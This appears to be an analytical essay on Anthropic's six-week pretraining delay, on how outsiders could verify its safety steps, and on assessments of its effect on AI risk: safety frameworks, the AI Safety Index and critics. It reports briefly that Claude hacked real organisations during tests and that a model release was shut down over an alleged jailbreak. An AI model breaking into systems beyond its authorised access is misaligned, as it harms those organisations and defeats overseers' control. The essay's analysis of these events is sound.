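Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. According to WPXI, he said no incident had prompted the decision, and the delay would be longer if safety work hadn't progressed enough by then. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day.

UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic had held back some releases while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. It had also delayed full use of an advanced model inside the company to allow more tests and closer monitoring. It would try waiting 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build later ones.

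Three internal models finished training between July and October, or about one every five or six weeks. If that pace continues and the wait applies to each model, researchers will have to use an older model about a third of the time. This would be inconvenient, though much less so than the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei wants Congress to require.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. That is about 2 per cent of the company's staff, and a larger share of its researchers. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

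### How much is six weeks?

METR often describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose that length doubles every four months, or 17.4 weeks. In six weeks it grows by a factor of

$2^{6/17.4} \approx 1.27$

or about 27 per cent. If Anthropic would otherwise have had a model that could manage 50-hour tasks on a certain date, the delay would leave it with one that could manage about 39 hours. If the doubling time has since fallen to two months, six weeks is worth about 61 per cent.

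Both figures are probably too high. Anthropic postponed pretraining, but it continued other research on a smaller scale, and later stages of training can improve a model a lot.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because rivals are so close. If the nearest one is three months behind, Anthropic gives up nearly half its lead by delaying. But if progress has doubled in speed, a company that pauses for six weeks in a year still makes as much progress that year as it would have made in about 21 months at the old pace.

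### Who can check

News reports of these steps rely on Amodei's essay. Outsiders would need different evidence for each one:

| Step | What the public can see | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining put off until January | Nothing until the next model comes out | METR |
| Releases held back | Release dates, but not the original plans | METR, and customers who try models early |
| Internal use of a model delayed | Nothing | METR and Anthropic's staff |
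| 14-day wait | Nothing | METR, if it can see which models researchers use |
| Over 100 people moved to safety | Very little | METR and Anthropic's staff |
| 18,000 security problems fixed | Nothing | Outside security testers, if Anthropic lets them in |

The original schedule is the hardest thing to confirm, because large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons. METR may be able to help, since Anthropic had shown it forecasts for a future model during the autumn review. METR could also find out whether the people who moved are doing safety work. If METR's future assessments don't mention these steps, readers will have learned little about whether Anthropic carried them out.

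### How OpenAI responded

Deutscher reports that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman's reply to Amodei's essay, doesn't announce a new delay. It mentions only that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". That pause came two months before Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't claim to have set the example, though OpenAI's pause followed a safety failure and Anthropic says its own didn't.

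OpenAI also proposed a way to set common limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of log-perplexity, a measure closely related to the loss that Anthropic's founders studied in 2020, on which lower scores are better. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that nobody goes below until they can monitor their models well enough.

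A regulator would learn more from this than from a promise to wait six weeks, because it limits what a company builds and not just when it starts. But it would be hard to apply. Developers train on different data and split text into tokens in different ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and a model can improve a great deal after pretraining. Other developers would also have to publish a number they have so far kept secret.

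## Outside assessments of Anthropic's effect on AI risk

Even the most careful AI developer can make the world more dangerous if its presence makes its competitors hurry. Judging whether Anthropic has reduced the risk from AI therefore means comparing the world with one in which its founders never started the company, and perhaps stayed at OpenAI or went to Google. Nobody can observe that world, but outsiders could in principle look for evidence on each of the five main ways Anthropic could have affected the risk.

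| How Anthropic could matter | What would measure it | What people know so far |
|---|---|---|
| Added competition | Rivals' internal plans and release dates, before and after Anthropic's launches | OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT because of Claude |
| Research others use | Safety methods that rivals run on their own models | A Google DeepMind researcher wants to use one on Gemini |
| Practices others copy | The dates and wording of rivals' policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety frameworks |
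| Influence on law | Drafts of bills before and after Anthropic lobbied | It weakened SB 1047 and backed SB 53 |
| Where talented people work | What OpenAI did after its safety staff left for Anthropic | Almost nothing |

Philipp Dubach, a blogger, suggests comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. Constantin reports that by October, eight months later, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's scaling policy had been public for almost three years when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Z.ai a D- for its safety framework. This is some evidence against the race to the top, but it covers only one company, and Z.ai might have made the same progress if Anthropic had never existed.

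### Calvin's list and Amodei's

On 19 October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that Anthropic's defence of its leaked bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things the company had done that he thought fell short. Dario Amodei replied two days later with his own list of nine costly decisions. Mowshowitz published both lists.

Four of Calvin's complaints were about speed. Anthropic had a team designing its own chips, had signed compute deals worth $500 billion, was spending heavily on compute to accelerate AI research, and had reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. That partly answers the charge of hypocrisy, but these four complaints bear most directly on whether Anthropic adds to the race, and the work continued after his essay.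 Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026).

Calvin also objected to the scaling policy that replaced the promise to pause, and to the weaker compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for California. Amodei defended both because they gave the company flexibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new scaling policy a plan of action and notes that Anthropic can change it at any time, so readers have to trust the company.

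Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. One was a letter to Congress about the organisations that Claude had hacked during tests. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from this claim. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real organisations, but it leaves open whether a well-aligned model would have broken into them.

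Another comment was that "you can't do safety from second place". In his reply, Amodei kept a milder version of the idea. He still thinks leading by example works far better at the frontier.

The third was the draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if the model could foreseeably soon cause a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz thinks the summer's attack on Hugging Face showed that such thresholds are too high. Anthropic replied that it had taken the figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz welcomed one provision, which would have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

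The evidence for Amodei's own list varies a lot:

- **The Pentagon.** This is his best item, because court records document both the threat and the refusal.
- **Chip exports.** He says that supporting controls has caused trouble with partners Anthropic depends on. In July the company also declined to sign a letter on open-weight models from Nvidia's chief executive, whose chips it rents in huge numbers. Google and OpenAI had first abstained too, but then signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).
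- **Chinese-owned customers.** Amodei believes Anthropic is still the only frontier developer to turn them away. The estimate of lost revenue is the company's own.
- **SB 53.** Fortune (2025) confirms that no other major AI developer backed the bill. (Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, slightly before the year Amodei said he was describing.)
- **Biological safeguards.** Amodei says biologists joke about how restrictive they are. Outsiders can't easily check how many customers Anthropic has lost as a result.
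- **Mythos.** He says that many companies secured their systems during the four months before general release, but he gave no number. Three days after the release, the White House shut the models down over an alleged jailbreak. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, reports that this consisted of asking Fable to fix some code, and that it found only weaknesses that older models also found easily. The shutdown is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic released too soon.
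- **The power to block models.** Amodei asked for this in June, when few others in the industry would. The October draft made it much harder to use.
- **Public reports.** Anthropic publishes a great deal, though METR found that one risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.
- **The public benefit fund.** Five per cent of the company's shares is a lot of money, but giving it away doesn't directly make anyone's AI safer.

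Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for its principles than of its effect on rivals. No other major developer backed SB 53 or, by Amodei's account, cut off Chinese-owned customers. When rivals don't copy a decision like cutting off those customers, it helps only through Anthropic's own conduct. SB 53 is different because it now binds Anthropic's large competitors too.

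### Did the founders speed up AI?

Some critics in the AI safety movement call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" and say the harm they did began with GPT-2. These critics rely partly on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. By her account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and not release it immediately, so that the lead would give it time for safety work.

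OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of announcing it, and Hao reports that this helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had also co-written the paper on scaling laws, which let every competitor estimate roughly what it would gain from a bigger model. In 2017, Amodei and Tom Brown had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. The critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that this group was responsible for most of that speedup.

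The best reply is that other companies were scaling up too. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, a year after OpenAI announced GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. That is an elevenfold increase. If the largest models outside OpenAI had kept growing at that rate, one of them would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion after another

$12 \times \dfrac{\ln(175/17)}{\ln(17/1.5)} \approx 11.5 \text{ months,}$

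or around January 2021, only eight months after GPT-3. This is generous to the founders, because Microsoft was partly following GPT-2's example, and each tenfold increase costs much more than the last. The true delay might have been a year or two.

Paul Christiano, who worked with the founders at OpenAI, has offered another defence. He argues that if people develop AI slowly while chips keep improving, someone can later scale up suddenly, leaving society less time to adapt. He thinks avoiding this danger probably mattered more than the extra safety research a slower pace would have allowed. But companies make so many chips partly because of demand for AI, so going slower would have left fewer chips to scale up with. Christiano isn't neutral either, since he helped invent the technique for training chatbots and later served as one of Anthropic's trustees.

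Even if the charge is entirely fair, most of it concerns what the founders did at OpenAI, and GPT-3 would exist even if they had never left. Anthropic's own contribution to the acceleration began later, with the unreleased Claude that reportedly hurried OpenAI and with products that rivals had to match. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI released a similar agent in January 2025. OpenAI was probably already working on one, so Anthropic may have changed the release date by only a few weeks, or not at all.

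### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the most promising case of rivals copying Anthropic. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took credit in its review of the policy for getting both companies to write one.

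| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| How it ranks danger | Safety levels for a whole model | Low to critical, in four areas of risk | "Critical capability levels" in four areas |
| When it tests again | Effective compute grows fourfold | Effective compute doubles | Effective compute grows sixfold |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | No release above "medium", no further development above "high" | Put release or development on hold, or take other precautions |
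| When it first linked its safeguards to what rivals do | October 2024 | April 2025 | February 2025 |

The testing rule is the strongest sign of imitation. The companies could have chosen when to test in many ways, such as by date or by product launch, but all three used multiples of effective compute. The order of publication is also consistent with imitation.

But the three companies also had common influences. METR publicly promoted this kind of policy in the same month that Anthropic published its own. The British government asked developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and by late October OpenAI had said it was working on one. Google DeepMind described its framework as informed by a wider conversation about "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's phrase. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published something by the Seoul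 summit of May 2024 anyway, but Anthropic's example most likely led them to publish earlier and to make their frameworks more specific.

Anthropic was also the first of the three to write that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. Google DeepMind then wrote that its measures would be worth much less if others didn't adopt them, and OpenAI added a clause much like Anthropic's. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

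Competition could explain this without imitation, because all four companies were under the same pressure. But anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks because it went first should, on the same evidence, give it some of the blame for the loosening. People made decisions based on Anthropic's promises, and Mowshowitz thinks breaking those promises has made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another's commitments in future.

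The clearest recent example of another company imitating Anthropic is OpenAI's promise to match its pledge on embedded evaluators. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the promise shortly after Amodei's announcement.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It uses American school grades, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

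| Area | Number of indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
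| **Overall** | 37 | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **D- (0.88)** |

The other five were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies on public information and survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral, which publishes its models for anyone to download, objected that the criteria don't suit how it develops AI.

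Anthropic's lead has narrowed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76 and Meta 1.06. Anthropic's score barely changed in a year while those of its three main American rivals rose, as they should in a race to the top. But the institute had changed its indicators, and the same four companies had weakened their promises to pause, so it's hard to say how much safer the rivals became. Over the same year, xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65.

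The index is a decent guide to which company has better policies and explains them more fully. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. The areas also seem to count about equally, since the average of Anthropic's six letter grades is 2.55, close to its official score. A high grade for sharing information can therefore make up for a low one on existential safety, where Anthropic received a D+. That grade matters most for someone mainly worried about catastrophe.

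Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the panel ranked Anthropic first while criticising its "questionable military engagements". More importantly, the panel judged each company's own conduct, so Anthropic's grade wouldn't fall if it made its rivals rush, and the rivals would get the credit for any extra care it led them to take.

The institute also has possible biases both for and against Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute. But its president, Max Tegmark, is among Anthropic's sharpest critics, and the institute wants a ban on what Anthropic is trying to build.

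### Those who reject the project

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. People who agree with the statement can accept that Anthropic is the best of the developers and still want it to stop working toward superintelligence.

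Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but accuses the company of "tractability washing", meaning that it makes the safety problem look solvable and so makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. In a debate with Shapira, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence, according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025).

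If Shapira is right, the largest harm may be that governments are less likely to forbid the danger when a respected company says it can manage it. None of the usual measures would detect this effect. Amodei does argue against a pause. But warnings from a frontier developer have probably made politicians take the danger more seriously, and some now ask for more than he does. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, responded to the September essay by calling for a ban on AI that improves itself and for civil and criminal liability for developers. In November Amodei conceded that such self-improvement might need limits, but he didn't say where they should be.

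According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic has described the risks at length in its publications, which could help the plaintiffs show that it knew of the danger. A company that expects its warnings to be used against it in court has a reason to publish fewer of them, which would make the industry harder to monitor.

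Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei told CNN that Coxon had also called Anthropic the most responsible of the developers. Someone who accepts both statements could reasonably prefer Anthropic to its rivals and still wish that none of these companies were building these models.
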